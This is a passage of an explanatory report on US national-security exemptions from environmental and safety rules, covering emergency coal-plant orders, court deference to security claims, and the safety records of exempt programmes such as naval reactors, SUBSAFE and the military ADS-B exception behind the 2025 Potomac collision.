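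On 23 May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to remain available, eight days before its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it. Neither the company nor the regional grid operator had asked for the order. Wright renewed it in August and November. By the end of the year he had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit had a broken valve and could not run when he ordered it to stay open. Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping Campbell open at $80 million through September.

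Officials cited AI mainly when they described future demand. On 8 April 2025, the day he exempted the coal plants from the toxic-pollution rule, Trump also signed an order on the electricity grid. In it he blamed surging demand partly on AI data centres and told Wright to use his emergency power more systematically. In a July study, the Energy Department projected about 100 gigawatts of additional peak demand by 2030, half of it from data centres. Wright linked the study to the AI race. But he justified his first order for Campbell mainly by citing possible shortages in the Midwest that summer.

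A shortage expected within weeks is a much stronger reason for an emergency order than one forecast for 2030. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups made a similar argument when they challenged the Campbell orders in a federal appeals court. Utilities and states can meet later demand through ordinary planning, including by postponing a closure themselves. The department's study probably also overstated the gap, because it assumed announced closures would go ahead and counted few replacements beyond projects already well advanced.

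The best argument for keeping old plants is that companies can often build data centres faster than utilities can build power stations, and reopening a dismantled plant is very difficult. But ninety-day orders are a poor way to keep a plant for years, because its owner cannot know whether another order will come and so has little reason to hire permanent staff or pay for major repairs.

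## Do courts stop weak security claims?

The lawsuit over the coal-plant exemptions stalled before any judge decided whether the exemptions served national security. American judges rarely answer that question even when such cases reach a ruling. They are much more willing to decide whether the law gave an official the power he claimed. A president who acts without authority from Congress can therefore lose even during a war, while an official who has that authority can often win with a weak security claim.

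### Why judges defer

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Navy sonar, Chief Justice John Roberts explained why judges defer to the executive on security. He wrote that decisions about how to train and equip a military force require professional military judgement, and that most judges do not start the day with briefings on new threats. Supporters of deference add that voters can remove a president who gets security wrong, but not a federal judge.

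Courts defer to security claims to varying degrees. In 1971 a federal appeals court declined to consider an environmental complaint from people living near an Army arsenal built to make chemical and biological weapons, because it thought the matter belonged to the other branches of government. The same year, according to Walker, another appeals court saw considerable merit in a claim that the Atomic Energy Commission had broken environmental law when it approved a nuclear test. The court still let the test go ahead after the government warned that a delay could cost millions of dollars and harm arms-control talks.

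### Steel mills and tariffs

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he could have sought a court order delaying the strike under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, but chose not to. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to seize property, but government lawyers called its procedure too slow for the crisis. Eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to take the mills.

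The majority did not find that the country could do without the steel. It found that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to seize it. Justice Robert Jackson, who had been President Roosevelt's attorney general, agreed with the result but wrote separately. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, saw both "practical advantages and grave dangers" in leaving presidential powers undefined. He sorted them into three categories:

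- If Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is "at its maximum".
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb". He can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot control.

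Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize property this way, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Youngstown Case*. Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, citing Roosevelt's wartime seizures. Jackson's categories are still influential, and none of them depends on whether the threat is real.

The Court took a similar approach to President Trump's tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" mainly from abroad. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

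In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax, and that the government could not name any other statute in which it did. The Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

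The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits amounted to a genuine emergency. The government had argued that no court could review the emergency declaration. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) observes that Trump used the tariffs to press other countries on foreign policy, but the ruling did not depend on his motives.

Roberts expressed suspicion of emergency claims in one part of his opinion. He quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and pointed out that Congress would in effect need a veto-proof majority to end one. He also argued that even in an emergency, a president needs clear authority from Congress for a step that important to the economy. Only two other justices joined that part. Three more reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way, as the Congressional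 Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. The ruling therefore does not commit the Court to reading every emergency law narrowly.

The Supreme Court's ruling also came late. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so importers kept paying the tariffs in the meantime.

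Courts have been more willing to uphold tariffs under another law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports after the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. Because Congress had clearly granted this power, steel importers had to challenge the finding itself, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to examine whether the evidence supported it.

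### Navy sonar

The Navy trains with powerful sonar to find quiet submarines, and the sound can injure whales and dolphins. Between 2006 and 2008, officials excused this training from parts of three environmental laws. The Congressional Research Service and the Supreme Court's opinion describe four decisions:

| Date | Law | Who decided | Stated ground | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | Marine Mammal Protection Act | Secretary of defense | Necessary for national defence | Six months |
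| January 2007 | Marine Mammal Protection Act | Deputy secretary of defense | Necessary for national defence | Two years |
| January 2008 | Coastal Zone Management Act | President Bush | "Paramount interest of the United States" | Exercises off southern California |
| January 2008 | National Environmental Policy Act | Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body | "Emergency circumstances" | Nine of those exercises |

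The January 2008 decisions were a response to a court order. The environmental group NRDC had sued because the Navy began a series of 14 exercises without a full environmental study. That month a district judge, who had toured a Navy ship to see how the sonar worked, let the training continue if the Navy took six precautions. The Navy objected to two of them. One required it to switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the 200 yards it had accepted as a condition of its 2007 exemption. The other required it to cut the sonar's power by 75 percent in certain water conditions.

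The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, doubted that there was a true emergency. The Navy had known since it first planned the exercises that it had to study their environmental effects, and the court called the judge's order "entirely predictable".

In November 2008 the Supreme Court removed the two precautions. Senior officers had said the limits would prevent realistic training. Roberts weighed this against possible harm to an unknown number of the animals that the plaintiffs studied and watched. He wrote that military interests "do not always trump other considerations", but he did not think this case was close.

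The lower courts had evidence that the officers were exaggerating. The Navy had switched off its sonar 27 times in eight earlier exercises, and it had certified ships for deployment without training their crews in the water conditions at issue. Roberts replied that the earlier shutdowns came at unimportant moments, and that sailors most need practice in conditions they seldom meet. These answers are reasonable, and they show that the Court did more than accept the Navy's word, but it still relied on the officers for the key prediction of how much training the Navy would lose.

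The majority did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law or whether the emergency was genuine. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that the Navy itself had predicted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and about 170,000 behavioural disturbances. The Navy expected to finish the full study in January 2009, a month after its last exercise. She argued that the Navy should have asked Congress for an exemption. Instead it went to a White House council that had no power to set the law aside and acted within days, without notifying NRDC.

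The lawsuit still had some effect. The Navy did not challenge the other four precautions in the Supreme Court, one of which kept the sonar at least 12 miles from the coast.

### Toxic waste at Groom Lake

Former workers at the secret Air Force site near Groom Lake could not argue about the evidence in public, as both sides could in the sonar case. They said open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). In 1994 they brought two lawsuits to enforce the waste law, one against the Air Force and one against the EPA.

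The workers' suit against the EPA had some success. After they filed it, the agency inspected the base and the Air Force completed an inventory of its waste. Judge Philip Pro then ruled that the waste law contained no exception for classified reports, so the EPA had to publish its findings unless the president exempted the base. The ruling led President Clinton to sign an exemption in September 1995. In its text (Federal Register, 1995), Clinton said he did not mean to imply that the law would otherwise have required disclosure.

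The suit against the Air Force failed because of the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets the government withhold evidence from a trial. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then find a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret, but gives the claim the "utmost deference". Once the judge accepts the claim, the other side cannot get the evidence, however badly it is needed.

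Pro read classified statements in private and accepted the claim. The Air Force would not confirm whether the base had any hazardous waste, and without that fact the workers could not prove their case. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), reasoning that an enemy could combine harmless-looking facts into a revealing "mosaic". The same argument could cover almost any fact about the base, though it is plausible for a secret aircraft base, where chemical waste might reveal what the aircraft are made of.

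The workers also argued that Congress had replaced the privilege with the presidential exemption, which a president must sign. The appeals court disagreed. It suggested that a citizen could still sue over whether an exemption was in the country's paramount interest, but that the government might invoke the privilege in that lawsuit too. One of the three judges, Wallace Tashima, accepted the need for secrecy but thought secrecy should require a presidential order, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the workers' appeal in November 1998.

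*United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which established the modern state secrets privilege, shows the danger of courts deferring so strongly to the government. The widows of three civilians killed in the crash of an Air Force bomber asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold it without any judge reading it. Decades later the government declassified the report, which described poor maintenance and contained little or nothing about the secret equipment on board. The families tried to reopen the case, but in 2005 an appeals court refused, reasoning that details about the bomber itself might have seemed sensitive at the time.

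### Border barriers

Congress removed most of the courts' power to review legal waivers for border barriers. Challengers may raise only constitutional claims, so they cannot argue that a particular waiver was unnecessary, even though necessity is the only finding the law requires.

Secretaries under presidents of both parties have used the power. Michael Chertoff, who served under George W. Bush, issued five waivers for about 700 miles of barriers and other works. One, in April 2008, set aside more than thirty laws. In October 2023 the Biden administration waived 26 federal laws for barriers in Starr County, Texas. The lists overlap heavily and each applies to a different stretch of land, so their combined total would be a poor measure of how much law the waivers displaced.

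Opponents of the waiver power have argued that Congress handed its lawmaking power to a cabinet secretary, and that waiving a law amounts to repealing it without a vote. Walker describes five district court rulings between 2005 and 2019 that all upheld the waiver power. The judges thought the statute gave the secretary enough guidance because the power covered only border construction. They also held that a waiver doesn't repeal a law, since the law still applies everywhere else. In Jackson's terms, the secretary was acting with the full authority of Congress.

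### When judges looked behind the claim

Judges sometimes test a security claim and reject it. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. The case involved press freedom, so the government had to meet a heavy burden of proof.

In *Makua v. Rumsfeld* (2001), a federal judge in Hawaii stopped the Army's live-fire training while a lawsuit over its environmental review continued. According to Walker, the judge found that the training threatened serious harm to natural and cultural sites, while a delay would barely affect military readiness. In October 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not use military construction money for parts of the border wall. The law required the projects to be necessary to support the armed forces, and the court found that they mainly helped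 a civilian agency. But the Supreme Court had already let construction continue during the appeals, and it set the ruling aside after President Biden stopped the work. In 2026 two federal courts reached opposite results over the Pentagon's security designations of the AI company Anthropic.

In the Hawaii and border-wall cases, judges could compare the security claim with the evidence in front of them, without having to decide how dangerous a foreign threat was.

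Individual cases cannot show how often courts reject security claims. Walker's survey of environmental suits concentrates on the Supreme Court and the western federal courts and does not count outcomes. The best-known statistical study, by Lee Epstein and three colleagues in 2005, covers a related question: whether the Supreme Court decides civil rights and liberties cases differently in war and peace. Over about six decades of decisions, the justices were substantially more likely to rule against rights claims during wars and other crises, but only in cases unrelated to the war. There was no such effect in the cases most closely connected with the war.

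That result is a reason not to assume that judges simply defer to the government in wartime. The explanation may be that in war cases the justices focus on whether Congress authorised the action, as they did in the steel mills case. But the study did not cover disputes over environmental or safety waivers, and it could not include weak claims that nobody challenged in court.

### Is deference justified?

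Courts have good reason to be cautious about stopping an urgent action. In the sonar case, Roberts argued that the Navy should not have to wait until it could no longer train its forces before asking for relief, because by then it might be too late. But judges can review a claim without stopping the activity, and the Navy went on training throughout the lawsuit. Courts can also rule quickly, as they did in the steel case, which they settled in eight weeks. Urgency is a poor reason to defer to a two-year exemption, since a judge has time to examine the facts before it ends.

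Secrecy is a harder problem because officials may know things they cannot safely disclose, and a judge may not see what a foreign government could learn from a routine document. Judges can read classified evidence in private, as Pro did, but then they usually hear only the government's side. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, relying on the Army's claim of military necessity. A federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because government lawyers had withheld reports that contradicted the Army.

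Elections are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because voters cannot judge secret evidence and most are unaffected by any one exemption. Biden stopped building the border wall after winning the 2020 election, but the waiver power remained in the law, and his administration used it less than three years later.

Congress can make security findings easier to review by attaching tests that judges know how to apply. One such test in the Clean Air Act is whether the technology needed to comply is unavailable, which engineers can dispute in open court. A judge has much less basis for reviewing an exemption when the law requires only that it be in the country's "paramount interest".

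## What happened to safety where outside regulators were kept out?

Court cases are a poor guide to the safety of exempt programmes, because judges usually see a security exemption only after someone sues. Three military programmes operated for years with little outside regulation, and their safety records differ widely. American nuclear weapons plants contaminated land and water in several states. The Navy's nuclear ships have run since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Army helicopters flew near Washington's main airport without broadcasting their position, and in 2025 one of them collided with an airliner, though the missing broadcast did not cause the collision.

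### Nuclear weapons plants

From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the plants that made nuclear weapons and also decided whether those plants were safe. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, giving oversight of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission but leaving the weapons plants with an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy.

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used mercury to process lithium for hydrogen bombs, mostly in the 1950s. In 1983, after a local newspaper asked for the records, the Department of Energy disclosed that the plant had lost or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. When two environmental groups sued, the department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from the hazardous waste law.

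In April 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, Judge Robert Taylor ruled that the federal hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, applied to the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the plant could obey it and still make weapons parts. He also found that the plant was discharging pollutants without the permit the Clean Water Act required. Congress had passed the waste law in 1976, so for eight years officials had relied on an exemption that no court had confirmed. In 1987 the Department of Energy accepted that the law covered the chemical part of waste that was also radioactive.

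The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores of warheads and had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. Dozens of FBI and EPA agents raided it on 6 June 1989. Rockwell International, which ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and they brought no charges over the suspicion that the plant had secretly burned waste at night. The EPA and Colorado already had authority over the plant's chemical waste by 1989, so jurisdiction alone had not made it comply.

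The department's contracts were part of the problem because they had awarded bonuses mainly for production. Three weeks after the raid, Energy Secretary James Watkins announced that at least 51 percent of a contractor's bonus would depend on its environmental, health and safety performance.

#### Fines for federal plants

Ohio sued over pollution from Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not fine the Department of Energy for past violations of the waste and water laws, because Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity. A state first had to get a court order, and could seek fines only if the department disobeyed it.

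Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, signed in October 1992, which let states fine federal agencies under the waste law. For waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, the act protected the department from fines for three years, because there were too few places to treat such waste. Congress did not amend the Clean Water Act, so the Court's ruling still applies to that law. The president kept the power to exempt a site from the waste law, and Clinton used it for Groom Lake in 1995.

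New Mexico used the new power after a drum of waste from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory burst in an underground repository in the state in February 2014. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The accident exposed about twenty workers to small doses of radiation and closed the repository for almost three years. New Mexico sought $54 million in penalties, and the department eventually agreed to pay about $74 million, mostly for projects such as road repairs. The money came from federal taxpayers, so it probably put less pressure on the people responsible than a fine on a private company would have.

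#### The Safety Board

The waste law does little to prevent a nuclear accident. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board for that purpose in 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster drew attention to the Energy Department's ageing reactors. The board can inspect plants, demand documents and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant.

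In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nearly all safety at the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department agreed at first and took part in trials with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but then dropped the idea because it thought the benefits didn't justify the cost. The commission was more optimistic about outside regulation. For weapons work, officials reasonably worried that a regulator able to withdraw a licence could stop production of something the country had no other way to make.

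An advisory body depends heavily on access to information and sites, and on having enough members. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the Safety Board's access, and in December 2019 Congress strengthened the Board's legal right to it. The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum, but in 2025 it was down to two. A president can therefore weaken the Board by leaving seats empty, without an exemption or a vote in Congress.

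The Department of Energy has taken on more reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026. NPR reported in January 2026 that officials had cut hundreds of pages from the department's safety and security orders for these reactors, and had shown the new versions to the companies but not to the public. Among other changes, officials loosened groundwater protections and dropped the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

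The department both promotes the test reactors and judges their safety against a deadline. The old commission had the same conflict of interest at the weapons plants. Lighter rules may still be reasonable for the reactors, because they are not weapons plants and a small test reactor holds much less radioactive material than a power station.

#### The cost of the cleanup

The Department of Energy has estimated in recent years that its remaining cleanup will cost more than $500 billion. The largest share is for Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium for the first atomic bombs. The total is a poor measure of what self-regulation cost, because much of the contamination dates from before modern environmental laws, when private factories also dumped waste freely. Some of it would also have been hard to avoid with the methods of the 1940s.

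Secrecy did more identifiable damage. Y-12 stopped using mercury on a large scale in 1963, but people living downstream did not learn how much of it the plant had lost until twenty years later. An outside inspector with the right to publish would probably have told them sooner.

### Naval reactors

The reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers have even less outside regulation than the weapons plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license them, and Congress also excluded them from the Safety Board's authority. Yet the Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. The civilian industry, which the Commission does regulate, had a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

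The comparison is somewhat biased in the Navy's favour, because its reactors are smaller than those in power stations and seldom run at full power. The count also comes from the Navy itself. But GAO examined the programme's laboratories and training reactors in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies in their environmental, health and safety practices.

Admiral Hyman Rickover built and ran the naval reactor programme for more than thirty years. On 1 February 1982, the day after he left office, President Reagan's Executive Order 12344 preserved the arrangement, and Congress later made it permanent. A single director is responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal, including training their operators. The director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and serves for eight years, while most senior officers change jobs every two or three years.

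An eight-year term gives the director a reason not to approve shortcuts. An officer who expects to leave in two years can meet a deadline and let a successor deal with a cracked pipe, but a director in the second year of eight will probably still be in charge when the pipe fails. This protection is limited because the secretaries of energy and the Navy can agree to end the term early.

In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme for cheating on qualification exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for years before a sailor reported it.

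### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

The Navy was much less careful about the rest of the submarine than about the reactor until 10 April 1963, when the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people aboard. A court of inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The water probably caused electrical faults that shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air lines apparently froze and blocked them. Some later analysts think that an electrical failure came first.

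During the ship's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent of them below standard, but it left most of the others untested.

In December 1963 the Navy started SUBSAFE, a certification programme for submarines. It covers only the parts that keep water out and the systems that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. For each part, the builder must keep evidence that someone else can check, such as a measurement or test record for a particular weld, rather than a supervisor's assurance. If the evidence is missing, the Navy treats the part as uncertified, even if it looks sound.

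SUBSAFE also separates technical decisions from responsibility for cost and schedule. The programme manager is responsible for cost and delivery. Independent engineers decide which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among those. A separate safety office audits both. If a valve fails its test a week before sea trials, the manager can replace it, repair it or delay the trials, but cannot accept the failed valve just to avoid an expensive delay. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats the programme as a model for other dangerous technologies.

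Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 deaths. The *Scorpion* did not have full SUBSAFE certification, and the cause of its loss remains disputed. Better designs and peacetime conditions must explain some of the improvement, because several of the early boats were primitive and others sank during the world wars. Even so, more than sixty years without losing a certified submarine is strong evidence that SUBSAFE works.

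SUBSAFE does not catch everything. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for steel castings used in submarine hulls, and the Navy's system relied on those records. No submarine sank as a result, but the Navy had to check the affected ships, and the foundry's owner paid $10.9 million to settle the case.

### Military aircraft that do not broadcast

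Since January 2020, aircraft in the busiest American airspace have had to use ADS-B Out, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, position, height and speed every second. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal, and websites show flights on a live map. The Defense Department raised concerns about this public tracking in 2007, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed the requirement. The final 2010 rule had no security exception, and the FAA promised only to work with the military on its missions. Congress later barred the Transportation Department from requiring the equipment on fighters, bombers and other special-mission aircraft, according to the business aviation group NBAA (2019).

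#### From sensitive missions to training flights

In July 2019 the FAA let government aircraft switch off their ADS-B Out equipment, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, on sensitive missions such as combat air patrols, counter-terrorism and carrying important officials. The exception took effect at once. The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) explains that asking for public comment first would have drawn attention to the weakness the exception was meant to address.

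The agency that wanted to turn off the signal decided whether its own mission was sensitive. The FAA would check the effect on air traffic but make no "independent assessment" of the security claim. It also approved broad types of mission rather than individual flights, because it thought approving each flight could disrupt urgent operations. It expected agencies not to use the exception routinely but set no limit on how often they could use it.

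An Army aviation brigade near Washington made the exception part of its ordinary procedures. According to a presentation by the federal investigator who led the helicopter inquiry (McKenny, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*), the procedures barred crews from broadcasting on missions. They also barred crews from changing transponder modes in flight, so a crew could not broadcast during the ordinary part of a journey and stop only for the sensitive part.

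On the evening of 29 January 2025, a pilot in one of the brigade's Black Hawk helicopters was taking an annual evaluation with night-vision goggles. Although the flight was for training, the Defense Department considered it sensitive because of its routes and landing sites. At 8:48 p.m. the helicopter hit an American Airlines jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

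#### What caused the collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, mainly blamed the airspace and the way controllers managed it. It first cited the FAA for putting a helicopter route too near the path of landing aircraft, according to AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026). A helicopter over the river's east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet landing on runway 33.

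The FAA had plenty of warning. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. The FAA rejected a proposal from controllers to move the route, and it could not produce records of the yearly route reviews its rules required.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how controllers came to rely on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. When he first pointed out the jet, the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had it in sight, but he was probably looking at a different one. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether the crew had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. The crew missed that instruction because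 one of them had briefly pressed the transmit button. The instructor pilot again said he had the jet in sight. The helicopter was also flying at about 278 feet, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low.

The missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. The controller could already see the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's crew had probably tried to broadcast. About eight minutes before the collision, they went against their brigade's procedures and switched the transponder to a mode that should have sent the signal. No signal went out because the transponder was set up incorrectly.

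McKenny found the same fault in eight of the unit's helicopters, and the Army had not noticed it. The exception probably made the fault easier to miss, since crews who were not supposed to broadcast had little reason to check that they could.

The Army's weak safety management mattered more than the exception did. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters, so it could not tell how often they flew too high. On the stretch of the route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the height limit at some point, and most of the helicopter traffic in the area was military. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and its pilots had filed no hazard reports in the previous year.

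The FAA is independent of the Army and had the data and authority to move the route, but it did not act. The collision is therefore a poor example of what happens when a regulator is kept out.

#### The agreement in Congress

Congress moved to narrow the exception anyway. Airliners with ADS-B In can get earlier warnings of nearby aircraft, but the equipment works best when every aircraft broadcasts its position. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) estimates that a system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the system they had.

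Lawmakers took almost two years to agree on the rules for military aircraft. The defence act of December 2025 required military helicopters near Washington to warn other aircraft of their position, but allowed waivers for national security, and Homendy objected. The Senate unanimously passed a stricter bill, the ROTOR Act, the same month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Military ADS–B Out Loophole Act* (2026), drafted in January, would have limited the exception to the part of a flight involving sensitive activity. The House passed its own broader safety bill in April. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that by mid-November the two chambers had settled the civilian rules but not the military ones.

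Congressional negotiators announced a full agreement on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026. Under the terms described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer qualify for the exception. The FAA would have a year to update its rules and would have to review exceptions annually. The Transportation Department's inspector general would audit how well it did this. Special-mission aircraft would keep the exception (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Aircraft that must broadcast, including military ones, would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031.

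Congress had not passed the agreement as of 8 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Its sponsors expect to attach it to a year-end package, and ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) names the government funding bill as one of the most likely. The 2019 exception remains in force until the agreement passes and Trump signs it. Forty-seven of the NTSB's 50 recommendations after the collision remain open, according to Daleo's *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026).

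### Why some exempt programmes were safe

Naval reactors and weapons plants make a useful comparison because both belonged at least partly to the Department of Energy, operated in secret under Cold War pressure, and needed no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They differed in who could refuse unsafe work and in how quickly a mistake would show.

| Programme | Who judged whether the work was safe | Who was most exposed to a failure | How soon a failure would show |
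|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plants before 1989 | Officials and contractors who also had to meet production targets | Workers and neighbours | Often years later |
| Naval reactors | A director with an eight-year term | The crew | Usually at once |
| SUBSAFE | Engineers independent of the programme manager | The crew | Usually at once |
| Army helicopters near Washington | Army commanders, on a route drawn by the FAA | Crews and airline passengers | Only in a collision, because nobody acted on the near misses |

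The Navy also had a stronger motive to prevent accidents. A reactor accident on one ship could lead foreign governments to close their ports to all the others. The weapons plants had no comparable reason to worry about slow leaks into a creek, especially while the records were secret. This motive, rather than the director's long term or the engineers' independence, may explain most of the Navy's success.

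Crews on the Navy's surface ships also face the immediate consequences of a mistake, but the ships' record suggests that this motive is not enough to ensure safety. In the years before 2017, commanders in Japan kept sending destroyers to sea after the crews' training certifications had lapsed, because demand for the ships was high. GAO found that 37 percent of the certifications for cruisers and destroyers based there had expired by June 2017. That summer two of the destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. The people who needed the ships at sea could also excuse them from the training standard, whereas SUBSAFE does not let a programme manager excuse a valve from its requirements.

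The armed forces have not always regulated their own reactors well. The Army also had a reactor programme, and in January 1961 its small SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded during maintenance, killing three operators. The design meant that pulling a single control rod too far by hand could make the reactor surge out of control, and the rods had been sticking for months.

Rickover may have been exceptional, and no rule can guarantee a director like him. But Naval Reactors has kept its safety record for more than forty years under his successors, so his personality cannot be the whole explanation. The programme also trains its own operators and has had steady funding for decades. An agency that copied only the eight-year term might get a director with a secure job but little power to stop anything.

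## Do exemptions end, and which designs kept rules in force?

Congress deliberately made Naval Reactors' special status permanent. Most emergency powers should end when the emergency does, but scholars disagree about how often that happens.

### The ratchet debate

In his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that emergency powers rarely disappear completely, a pattern he calls a ratchet. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, the federal government raised taxes, spent more and regulated more during both world wars and the Depression. After each crisis it gave up much of the new power, but never all of it.

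Higgs's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* attributes much of the ratchet effect to opportunists inside and outside government, who play a part in each phase of a crisis. An agency that allocates steel in wartime, for example, has staff who want to keep their jobs and customers who depend on its decisions. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs adds that officials carry their wartime contacts and beliefs into later careers. He thinks no econometrician could find this legacy in a statistical series, which makes that part of his theory very hard to test.

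In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected to ratchet theories because nobody had identified a mechanism that lets emergency powers grow but stops them from shrinking. They argued that the legislators and judges who accept a power can also withdraw it, and could refuse it or attach an expiry date if they expected it to last forever. In a later exchange, *Emergencies and political change*, they added that a crisis can free a government from a bad status quo.

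The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Higgs wrote mainly about the size and reach of government, while Posner and Vermeule were answering lawyers who feared a permanent loss of constitutional rights. Earlier cases count against a universal ratchet, since New York ended its wartime labour dispensations in 1945 and Congress let price controls expire in 1953. But in some cases Posner and Vermeule's objection has a fairly simple answer, which is that a power can outlast its emergency because ending it takes a vote that its opponents cannot win. How Congress wrote the law determines whether they need that vote.

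### The National Emergencies Act

Congress can usually choose those terms, because American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress rather than from the Constitution (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*).

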